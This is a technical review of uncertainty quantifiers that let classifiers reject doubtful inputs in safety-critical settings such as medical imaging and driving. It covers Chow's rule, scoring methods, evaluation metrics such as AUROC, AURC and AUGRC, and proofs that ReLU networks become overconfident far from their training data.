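# Uncertainty quantifiers for rejecting inputs in safety-critical systems: their limits and the case for safety-assured ones

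## Uncertainty quantifiers and the decision to reject an input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a retinal scan "diseased" or "healthy", or a patch of a camera image "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "car". Most classifiers in use today are trained on labelled examples, and by default they return a class for every input, even when the answer is little better than a guess. An uncertainty quantifier is a second function that gives each input a number meant to be high when the classifier's output is likely to be wrong. A designer can use that number to withhold doubtful outputs and pass those cases to a fallback, such as a doctor, a simpler control system, or a manoeuvre that stops the vehicle.

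The idea of rejecting inputs is older than deep learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when a machine reading printed characters, some of them spoiled by worn print or electrical noise, should decline to identify one. Machine-learning researchers now call this selective prediction, abstention or the reject option. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, classes it as "safe fail", a safety engineering category that includes electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe the benefit as a change in the kind of failure. Rejection replaces a wrong class, which the rest of the system cannot tell from a right one, with a missing output, which is easy to notice and plan for.

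For an input x, the classifier returns a class f(x) with an uncertainty score u(x), and the designer chooses a threshold t. The system accepts f(x) if u(x) is at most t and rejects the input otherwise. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) states the rule in this form; other works use a confidence score, which is high when uncertainty is low, and accept when it is high enough. Lowering t rejects more inputs and, if the score predicts errors well, lets fewer errors through. Since a system could avoid all errors by rejecting every input, which would make it useless, the designer needs some basis for choosing t.

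### Chow's rule

Chow's rule takes the threshold from two costs. Let E be the cost of accepting a wrong output and R the cost of a rejection, and let a right output cost nothing. For a given input x, let p(x) be the probability that f(x) is wrong. Accepting costs E × p(x) on average. Rejecting costs R, whatever the truth turns out to be. So rejection is the cheaper choice when

R < E × p(x), or in other words p(x) > R / E.

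The decision on one input does not affect the loss on the next, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time gives the lowest average loss that any rejection rule can reach. The classifier should return the most probable class because that minimizes p(x).

If missing a tumour is a hundred times as bad as asking a radiologist for a second reading, the machine should reject an input whenever the probability of error exceeds 1%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a milder two-class example in which an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.2, so the machine answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. With two classes, rejection never reduces the expected loss if its own loss is at least half that of an error, because the more likely class is wrong at most half the time.

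The cost of a rejection can vary with the input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) makes it a function of the input, which suits driving, because handing over control is more dangerous at speed in a tunnel than in a car park. The cost of an error can vary too. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, replace E × p(x) with the conditional risk, which is the sum, over all possible true classes, of each class's probability times the cost of answering f(x) when that class is the true one. Mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow can then count for more than the reverse error.

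Often nobody can assign a value to R, for instance when errors are measured in injuries and rejections in minutes of a specialist's time. Franc and his co-authors therefore studied two other formulations. In the first, the designer fixes the highest tolerable selective risk (wrong accepted outputs divided by all accepted outputs) and accepts as many inputs as that allows. In the second, the designer fixes the coverage, the share of all inputs that the machine accepts, and makes the selective risk as small as possible. They proved that both formulations lead to the same strategy as Chow's costs, which is to order the inputs by conditional risk, accept from the lowest risk up, and stop at a cut-off, deciding at random, if necessary, for inputs exactly at the cut-off. The quantifier u(x) therefore only has to put the inputs in the right order and need not be a probability.

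All of this assumes that the true probabilities are known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The loss can be large. If the cost ratio is 1% and the machine estimates an error probability of 0.5% for an input whose true error probability is 5%, it accepts the input at an expected cost of 5R, whereas rejecting it would have cost R.

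As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold an input falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But when errors are serious, the acceptable chance of error falls towards zero, and telling a 0.5% chance from a 5% one takes many examples of rare mistakes. The rule therefore seems most demanding where safety matters most. Theoretical work, including *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), still treats it as the standard for optimal rejection. It is probably best read as an ideal that real quantifiers approximate.

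### Computing the score

A neural network for classification outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the largest of these, here 0.16. It takes almost no extra computation. Rabanser describes it as the traditional baseline and says it has been overconfident on ambiguous and unrecognisable inputs.

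*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives two reasons to distrust a classifier's output probabilities. First, training prioritises correct answers over accurate probabilities, so a prediction made with 99.9% probability is not necessarily safer than one made with 95%. Second, the probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of the above". A classifier that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, has to label a squashed insect as a digit. The first reason needs a qualification. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) notes that the usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities give the best expected result. But this holds on average over the whole population, whereas training uses a finite sample in which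 every label is treated as certain. A large network can fit such a sample almost perfectly, and it then gets the lowest loss by assigning near-certainty to every training label.

Entropy uses all the softmax outputs instead of only the largest. It is the sum of −p × log p over the classes, often divided by the logarithm of the number of classes so that a uniform output scores 1. Outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their scaled entropies are 0.61 and 0.87. If the outputs are true probabilities, both inputs have a 40% chance of error, so Chow's rule with equal error costs treats them the same. Entropy can therefore rank inputs in the wrong order even when the probabilities are perfect.

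Other scores are based on disagreement between predictions. Dropout switches off random units in a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network is in use. The network processes the same input many times with different units missing, and the software averages the softmax outputs. The score is either one minus the largest average or the spread between runs. Aravantinos and Schlicht warn in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that the repeated runs take computing power and time, both scarce in a car.

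A deep ensemble does the same with separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors recommend five by default, all trained on the same data, but each with its own random starting weights and data order. The networks tend to agree on inputs like those in the training data and may diverge elsewhere. But they may all make the same mistake, in which case the ensemble's uncertainty estimate will be low.

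Distance scores use an input's position in feature space instead of the network's probabilities. That position is given by the list of numbers with which a late layer of the network represents the input. Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method in which training pulls each example towards the centre of its own class and pushes it at least a set margin away from the other centres. In use, the machine rejects an input that lies too far from every centre. Zoppi and colleagues include a related check that runs the classifier on the input's nearest neighbours and counts how many receive the same class, which requires no access to the network's interior. Distance scores are unreliable when the network discards the detail that makes an input strange, because it will then place that input near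 a familiar cluster.

Evidential models output a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class. With K classes and total evidence S, a common uncertainty score is K / (K + S), which equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls as evidence increases. For example, three classes and 12 units of evidence give 3/15, or 0.2. The term "evidence" can mislead, because it is an output of a trained network and the formula does not force it towards zero on an input unlike anything in the training data.

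In most of the 76 papers that Hasan and colleagues reviewed, the rejection score comes from an already trained classifier. In the rest, rejection is part of the training, either as an extra class or as a second output that learns when to withhold the classifier's prediction.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and altered inputs

Researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or from limits of the sensors, and more training data of the same kind will not remove it. For example, an image of a person half hidden behind a van may not show whether the person is an adult or a child. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could in principle supply.

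Suppose four networks judge whether a shape in an image is a cyclist. For one image, all four output 0.5. For another, two output 0.99 and two output 0.01. The average is the same for both images, so a score that uses only the average cannot distinguish them. Four outputs of 0.5 suggest that the image is ambiguous, while a split between 0.99 and 0.01 suggests that the training data did not determine how the networks should classify that kind of image. Only a score that measures the spread between the networks can detect this second case.

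Softmax scores work best on ambiguous inputs, which lie where classes overlap. Varshney explains that where training examples are dense, the boundary between two classes runs through the region of overlap, so closeness to the boundary is a fair sign of uncertainty. But Zoppi and colleagues hold that uncertainty measures provide almost no useful information about aleatoric uncertainty. That seems too strong for entropy, which is high exactly where a well-fitted classifier's training data contain both classes.

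This reasoning doesn't hold for unfamiliar inputs. Where there were few or no training examples, the boundary's position reflects the design of the learning method rather than the data, and Varshney calls distance from it "fairly meaningless" there. An unfamiliar input can lie far from every boundary and get a confident answer. He advises always sending cases with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever the score.

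An attacker can deliberately change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gets it wrong. The altered image is not ambiguous, and to a person it does not look unfamiliar either. An attacker who knows about the quantifier can also search for a change that keeps u(x) below the threshold, so the resulting errors are not a random sample of the classifier's mistakes.

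### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 10,000 inputs wrong, and the quantifier rejects 160 of the wrong outputs and 490 of the right ones. These made-up figures fit the kind of four-cell table that Zoppi and colleagues use.

| | Right output | Wrong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,310 | 40 | 9,350 |
| Rejected | 490 | 160 | 650 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

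Five rates follow from the table:

- Coverage is 9,350 / 10,000, or 93.5%.
- Selective risk is 40 / 9,350, or 0.43%.
- The residual error rate, wrong accepted outputs over all inputs, is 40 / 10,000, or 0.40%.
- Missed errors, the wrong outputs that the quantifier fails to reject, are 40 / 200, or 20% of all errors.
- False rejections are 490 / 9,800, or 5% of all right outputs.

By most standards this is a useful quantifier. Rejecting 650 inputs at random would have caught about 13 errors, and this one catches 160. The share of inputs that end in an accepted error falls from 2% to 0.40%. Three rejections in four are unnecessary, but in Chow's terms that is tolerable. Without the quantifier the errors cost 200E; with it the bill is 40E + 650R, which is lower as soon as an error costs a little over four times as much as a rejection. (R has to include the fallback's own mistakes. A tired radiologist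 also gets some of the 650 wrong.)

The 40 missed errors reach the rest of the system with low uncertainty scores, so later components get no warning that they may be wrong. The rates also don't distinguish between kinds of error, so selective risk is the same whether all 40 are harmless confusions or missed pedestrians. Aravantinos and Schlicht, writing about cars, argue that "false negative" is too coarse a category for safety work, and that engineers should count a missed pedestrian separately from a missed bicycle, and a small error in a vehicle's heading separately from a large one. Other measures of a quantifier's quality compare scores across all thresholds instead of at one.

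### Calibration and ranking

Calibration and ranking are two properties of a score that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. In Rudner and Toner's illustration, if a calibrated system for eye scans gives each image in a group an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten of those images show disease. Ranking is how well the score orders wrong outputs above right ones.

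A score can be calibrated and still be useless for rejecting inputs. The classifier in the worked example is right 98% of the time. If the quantifier reports a 2% chance of error for every input, its score is calibrated, because the reported chance of error exactly matches the observed error rate over the 10,000 inputs. But the score can't separate one input from another, so the machine accepts every input if t is at least 0.02 and rejects every input if t is lower.

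A score can also be a poor estimate of the probability of error and still separate wrong outputs from right ones. Suppose the score is 0.002 for each of the 200 wrong outputs and 0.001 for each right one. These values are very inaccurate as probabilities of error, but a threshold of 0.0015 rejects every wrong output and no right ones.

Developers commonly repair a badly calibrated score after training by fitting a curve that maps it to observed frequencies. Rabanser shows that if the curve always rises, the inputs keep their order, so the available trade-offs between errors and rejections do not change. Calibration is still useful because Chow's R / E is a probability, and a designer can compare it directly only with another probability. If the score only ranks inputs, the designer has to find t by trying thresholds on labelled cases, and the result depends on future cases resembling those.

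### From a useful score to a safety argument

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers tend to differ over that dependence. Aravantinos and Schlicht treat a quantifier as a fault detector whose continuous output matters only as a means to a yes-or-no decision. They propose to judge it by its diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it detects, as engineers judge detectors of hardware faults under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. In the worked example, the coverage is 80%.

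An average of 80% on test data may be enough to justify installing the quantifier, but it is not enough for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case requires a figure that will still hold for the inputs the system receives in use, such as in bad weather or at a hospital with a different scanner. Rudner and Toner grant that ensembles often give good uncertainty estimates, but say that users who must be able to trust a system to spot its own likely failures should not consider ensembles reliable. As of 2024, they saw no way to get mathematical guarantees without unrealistic assumptions.

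A quantifier that closed this gap would be "safety-assured", a working term rather than an established one. It would have an explicit bound on missed errors, stated conditions under which the bound holds, evidence for both, and a way to detect when the conditions fail. The quantifier in the worked example does not qualify, because its figure of 20% missed errors comes from one set of 10,000 inputs, with no stated conditions under which it holds and no way to detect when the inputs change.

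## How missed errors are measured

The 20% missed-error rate in the worked example holds at one threshold, and a different threshold can change which of two quantifiers performs better. Researchers therefore usually summarise performance across all thresholds in a single number. Such numbers make methods easy to compare, but readers can rarely tell from them how many dangerous errors will get through.

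### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of wrong outputs that the quantifier rejects against the share of right outputs that it rejects, at each value of t. The quantifier in the worked example rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, which gives one point on the curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. If the quantifier in the worked example had only two possible scores, one for "accept" and one for "reject", its AUROC would be 0.875.

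AUROC does not depend on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a second classifier gets 2,000 of 10,000 inputs wrong, and its quantifier also rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. The AUROC is again 0.875, but 400 wrong outputs get through instead of 40. AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. A hospital that can do second readings for only 7% of its scans gains nothing from a quantifier that does well only when it rejects half the scans.

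The false-positive rate at 95% detection describes a single point on the curve. The researcher sets t so that the quantifier rejects 95% of the wrong outputs, then reports the share of right outputs it also rejects. In the worked example, this threshold would miss 10 errors instead of 40. If the false-positive rate were 30%, catching those 30 extra errors would add 2,450 false rejections. The rate gives no information about the remaining 5% of errors, which reach the rest of the system.

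Many papers use the abbreviation FPR95 the other way round. They set t so that the machine accepts 95% of the right outputs, and report the share of wrong outputs it also accepts. The worked example scores 20% by that definition.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve does take the classifier's accuracy into account. The researcher sorts the N test inputs from the least uncertain to the most uncertain and accepts them one at a time. After k acceptances the coverage is k / N. With R(k) for the selective risk at that point, the area under the curve, AURC, is the average:

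AURC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N

A lower AURC is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares scores for image classifiers, uses this form and averages over random orderings of inputs with the same score. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the trapezoidal rule and divides by a slightly narrower range of coverages, which gives slightly larger values. It also warns that pooling the predictions from five rounds of testing can give an AURC quite different from the average of the five separate AURCs. Values from two papers are comparable only if both computed the area the same way.

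A low AURC can come from a good score or simply from an accurate classifier. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, points out that a classifier with many errors has a high AURC even when its score separates right from wrong perfectly. For a classifier that is wrong on 40% of inputs, the perfect ranking gives an AURC of about 0.09. One that is wrong on 2% gets 0.02 with random scores. The same work therefore reports a relative AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one:

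relative AURC = (AURC − AURC of perfect ranking) / (AURC of random ranking − AURC of perfect ranking)

### Generalised risk

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to averaging selective risk at all. Selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose scan the machine has already accepted. But when only a few outputs have been accepted, a single error among them makes the selective risk very high, so AURC, which averages selective risk, depends heavily on a few confident errors. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead, which gives the residual error rate. They call this generalised risk.

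The area under its curve, AUGRC, is that rate averaged over all coverages. Writing a for the classifier's accuracy, they derive

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

AUGRC is the probability that the prediction for a random test input is wrong and gets accepted when the threshold is the score of a second random input. Its two terms cover the cases where the second prediction is wrong or right. Both predictions are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and the first then has the lower score, and so is accepted, half the time. The first is wrong and the second right with probability a × (1 − a), and the first then has the lower score with probability 1 − AUROC.

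A made-up example shows the difference from AURC. Systems A and B each classify ten inputs and get three wrong. When each system's inputs are ranked from least to most uncertain, A's errors are in places 1, 9 and 10, and B's are in places 5, 7 and 8.

| Accepted | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalised risk, A | Generalised risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
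| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Now add a system C that gets four of ten wrong, in places 4, 6, 7 and 8.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
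| B | 70% | 0.667 | 0.166 | 0.115 |
| C | 60% | 0.625 | 0.256 | 0.170 |

C is less accurate than A and ranks its errors worse, but it has a better AURC. A's most confident error alone accounts for 0.293 of its AURC of 0.324. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the weighting as a logarithm. In a large test set, an error counts in proportion to −ln(q), where q is the share of inputs with higher confidence. An error has a weight of 4.6 if 1% of inputs have higher confidence, and 0.69 if half do. The corresponding weights in AUGRC are 0.99 and 0.5.

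Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, mainly because of a few of its 446 errors. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC partly measured mistakes in the test set. Across six data sets and 13 scoring methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the data sets.

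*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered replacing AURC with AUGRC but kept a version of AURC, because AUGRC gives less weight to selective risk at low coverage, the region the paper set out to study. The two measures ranked its methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Low coverage can matter for safety. If a system will act only on its most confident tenth of outputs, its designer should worry about confident errors. But the designer can then report the selective risk at 10% coverage directly, after checking the labels.

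### Out-of-distribution inputs and wrong outputs

Many papers use AUROC to measure how well the score separates out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary test inputs, rather than wrong outputs from right ones. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data. The hope is that a classifier does well on inputs like its training data and badly on everything else.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the wrong target for safety. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and they want a monitor to reject everything outside that set, which they call "out-of-model-scope" detection. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would discard any correct output on an out-of-distribution input and accept any error on an in-distribution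 one.

Their figures for brightened CIFAR-10 images show how large the difference can be. The network they used was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A detector that perfectly separates 1,000 originals from 1,000 images brightened by a factor of 2 would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It would reject all the brightened images, catching 196 errors but also discarding 804 correct outputs. It would accept all the originals, including 63 that the network got wrong, and so miss 24% of all errors.

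They repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with three ordinary image collections, nine out-of-distribution sets for each, and two network designs, making 54 scenarios. The out-of-distribution sets contained new classes, degraded images or deliberately altered images. Because they knew which images were out-of-distribution, they could simulate a perfect detector. Even for new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the classifier always made some errors on ordinary images too. The detector caught a smaller share of errors on degraded and altered images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

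The choice of target also changed which real detector looked best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most classifier errors, but it was not clearly the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They also found that monitors work better when the classifier's mistakes are removed from the data used to fit them. This raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

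Their argument seems right for counting missed errors, but the origin of an input still matters. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) agree that monitors should be judged on wrong outputs, but they want the test to include every hazard found in the safety analysis, because a monitor may catch errors in fog and miss them on unknown objects. Also, when an output is right in conditions that nobody tested, the designer had no evidence that it would be. An engineer may reasonably reject such an output and accept the loss of availability.

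Some measures are meant to cover both kinds of failure. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) uses two scores, each with its own threshold, and extends AURC to test sets that mix ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs. The extended area is never worse than the ordinary one, because it uses the most favourable thresholds. It is therefore optimistic, because a designer has to choose thresholds before seeing the inputs they will be used on.

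### Measures built for safety

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, use two rates. The remaining error rate is another name for the residual error rate, which is 0.40% in the worked example. The remaining accuracy rate is the number of accepted outputs that are correct divided by the number of all inputs, or 9,310 / 10,000 = 93.1%. The two rates add up to the coverage.

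Plotting the remaining error rate against the remaining accuracy rate for every threshold shows how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in errors. On CIFAR-10, Henne and colleagues could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, but this lowered the remaining accuracy rate to 75%.

The remaining error rate needs to be read alongside the remaining accuracy rate. Rejecting half of all inputs at random would halve the error rate, from 2% to 1% in the worked example, without making any accepted output more trustworthy. The selective risk would still be 2%, and the remaining accuracy rate would drop from 98% to 49%.

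Both rates treat each input separately and count every error the same. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start instead from what happens to the whole system after a prediction. They assign each prediction a safety return, which adds up how safe the following states are, and a mission return, which adds up progress on the task. Averaged over the test inputs:

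- safety gain = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it
- residual hazard = safety return of a perfect classifier − safety return with the monitor
- availability cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 for a rejected correct output and 1 otherwise. With these returns, the worked example has a safety gain of 1.6%, a residual hazard of 0.40% and an availability cost of 4.9%. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's original error rate of 2%.

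The more general definitions matter because they can reverse a favourable evaluation. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 driving simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They degraded the camera image with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. A monitor triggered the emergency brake when the image contrast was too low or a detection seemed implausible.

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
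|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The per-image count shows the monitor catching three-quarters of the errors and rarely interfering. The driving simulation shows it preventing half the accidents but removing 80% of the driving time. Part of that 80% arises because the simulation ended a run whenever the brake engaged, whereas a real car could drive on after a false alarm. Even so, the per-image count did not reveal the loss of driving time.

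They also tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing. Its safety gain was 0.805 when measured on separate landing zones, but 0.108 when measured on the zone the drone finally chose. A false rejection is itself dangerous here, because there may be no other safe zone and the drone then opens a parachute wherever it is. On some images, the monitor can make the landing less safe than it would be with no monitor.

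A low residual hazard can also come from a monitor that rejects everything. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the simple version of the three measures to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. With three monitors in series, the residual hazard fell to 10.5%, and the availability cost was 31.1%. On images with the heaviest noise, the residual hazard was zero, but the safety gain (0.816) and the availability cost (0.184) added up to one, which means the monitor rejected every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

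### Errors on pedestrians

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 images in the worked example show a pedestrian and that the classifier gets 40 of these wrong. Its other 160 errors are harmless, such as mistaking a litter bin for a post. Quantifier P misses a fifth of each kind, accepting 8 pedestrian errors and 32 harmless ones. Quantifier Q gives every correct output the same score as P does, but swaps the scores of the 32 pedestrian errors that P rejects with those of the 32 harmless errors that P accepts.

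| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors, all | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Missed errors on pedestrians | 8 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Missed harmless errors | 32 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Selective risk | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Residual error rate on pedestrian images | 1.6% | 8.0% |

P and Q rank the wrong outputs in the same positions, so they have the same AUROC, AURC and AUGRC, and the same selective risk at every threshold. But Q accepts every pedestrian error. If missing a pedestrian counts as a thousand times as bad as a harmless error, the weighted total of missed errors is 8,032 for P and 40,000 for Q.

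*UtilityBench* (2026) is about language models whose errors vary in severity, but it proves a general result that two systems can have equal selective risk at every coverage and still differ in how severe their errors are. It also proves that AURC can give the better score to the system with the worse overall utility. Refining the curve cannot fix this as long as its only input is whether each output was right or wrong.

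Weighting errors by severity keeps minor and serious errors from counting equally, provided someone can assign the weights. Guerin and colleagues give the example of road signs, where reading a 30 limit as a 20 is a much smaller mistake than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. But severity weights don't show whether the quantifier works badly for a particular group of people. Failing to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing is as serious as failing to detect one in a bright coat, and if dark clothing is rare in the test set, a high rate of missed errors for that group barely changes the average. An evaluation therefore has to report the rate for the worst group separately, along with the number of errors behind it. With only 40 pedestrian errors, each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so such rates also need confidence bounds.

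### The case for ranking measures

Someone developing a new uncertainty score doesn't know which threshold a hospital or carmaker will choose, or how much a rejection will burden them. A method that does better at 80% coverage could do worse at 95%. AUROC and the area measures let researchers compare methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, and they need only labelled test data.

Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2024), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, prove that for two-class problems a score reaches the highest possible AUROC exactly when it ranks inputs in order of their true probability of error. This is also a theoretical argument for using AUROC, because nobody can observe that probability for a single image, but AUROC can be computed from ordinary labels. When all errors are equally serious, Chow's rule requires the same order.

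The theorem assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training data. It concerns the best possible score, so it doesn't establish which of two imperfect scores is better at a given threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that AUROC does not always increase with the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, so choosing methods by AUROC can reduce accuracy on the accepted outputs. Ranking measures are best used to shortlist quantifiers, and a decision to install one requires figures at the threshold the system will use.

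### What a report should state

A reader can judge the safety of a quantifier only if the report gives:

- the source and number of the test inputs, and how many outputs were wrong
- the threshold, and whether the designer fixed it before the test
- the four counts at that threshold: right and wrong outputs, accepted and rejected
- missed errors by severity and for the worst group, with the number of errors in each
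- the same counts for each foreseeable hazard, such as fog or unknown objects, with wrong outputs as the target
- what the fallback does with rejected inputs, how often it fails and what delay it causes
- for any area measure, the formula, the treatment of ties and the method of pooling

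## Proofs about confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A measured rate of missed errors describes the inputs in one test set, whereas a proof can cover untested inputs. Researchers have proved several results about how uncertainty scores behave on out-of-distribution inputs. Most are negative, and they differ considerably in how much they rule out.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with an offset, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that nearly every network of this kind becomes almost certain of some class if an input lies far enough away. The proof has five steps:

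1. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so the whole network does too. The logit of class k is then v_k · x + a_k, where v_k holds one weight per input feature and a_k is a constant.
2. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns. They divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own weights and constants. Every region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it.
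3. Multiply the input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a ray, and because the regions are convex, the ray can't leave a region and come back. It must therefore enter a last region and stay there.
4. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is α × (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j), which grows in a straight line with α.
5. The softmax confidence in the leading class is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes). As the gaps grow, the sum goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1.

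Step 4 fails if two classes have identical weights in the last region, because the gap between them then stays constant. Hein and his co-authors find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network. The proof also excludes rays along which two classes tie for the fastest growth, but a randomly chosen ray has zero probability of being one.

In a made-up example, a network classifies a patient as healthy or diseased from a single blood reading x. Its training readings all lie between 0 and 4. It has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 3). The logit for "healthy" is always 4, and the logit for "diseased" is 2h₁ − h₂. The gap between them (diseased minus healthy) is 2x − 4 for readings from 0 to 3 and x − 1 for higher ones.

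| Reading | Gap (diseased − healthy) | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | healthy | 88.1% |
| 2 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | diseased | 88.1% |
| 4 | 3 | diseased | 95.3% |
| 10 | 9 | diseased | 99.99% |
| 20 | 19 | diseased | 99.999999% |

If the system rejects every output with confidence below 95%, it rejects a reading of 3, which is well within the range of its training data, and accepts a reading of 20, which may come from a broken instrument.

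Developers often reduce overconfidence by dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature, but the same overconfidence then appears at more extreme inputs. At a temperature of 10, the confidence for a reading of 20 drops to 87%, but it returns to the value in the table at a reading of 191. Hein and his co-authors point out that a reject option doesn't help either, since any threshold below full confidence accepts all inputs beyond some distance.

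A range check that rejects anything above 4 would solve the problem if the input were a single blood reading. Range checks are weaker with many features, because individually normal values can form an abnormal combination.

### Noise images and training to be unsure

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem doesn't apply to images directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps. They took images of random noise, multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident, and then clipped the values back into the valid range. Ordinarily trained networks on four standard image sets were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

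The theorem makes no assumption about training, so it also covers "confident classifiers", which developers train to give low confidence on artificial inputs around the edge of the training data. This training can lower confidence where the artificial inputs lie, but further out the gaps between logits still grow linearly.

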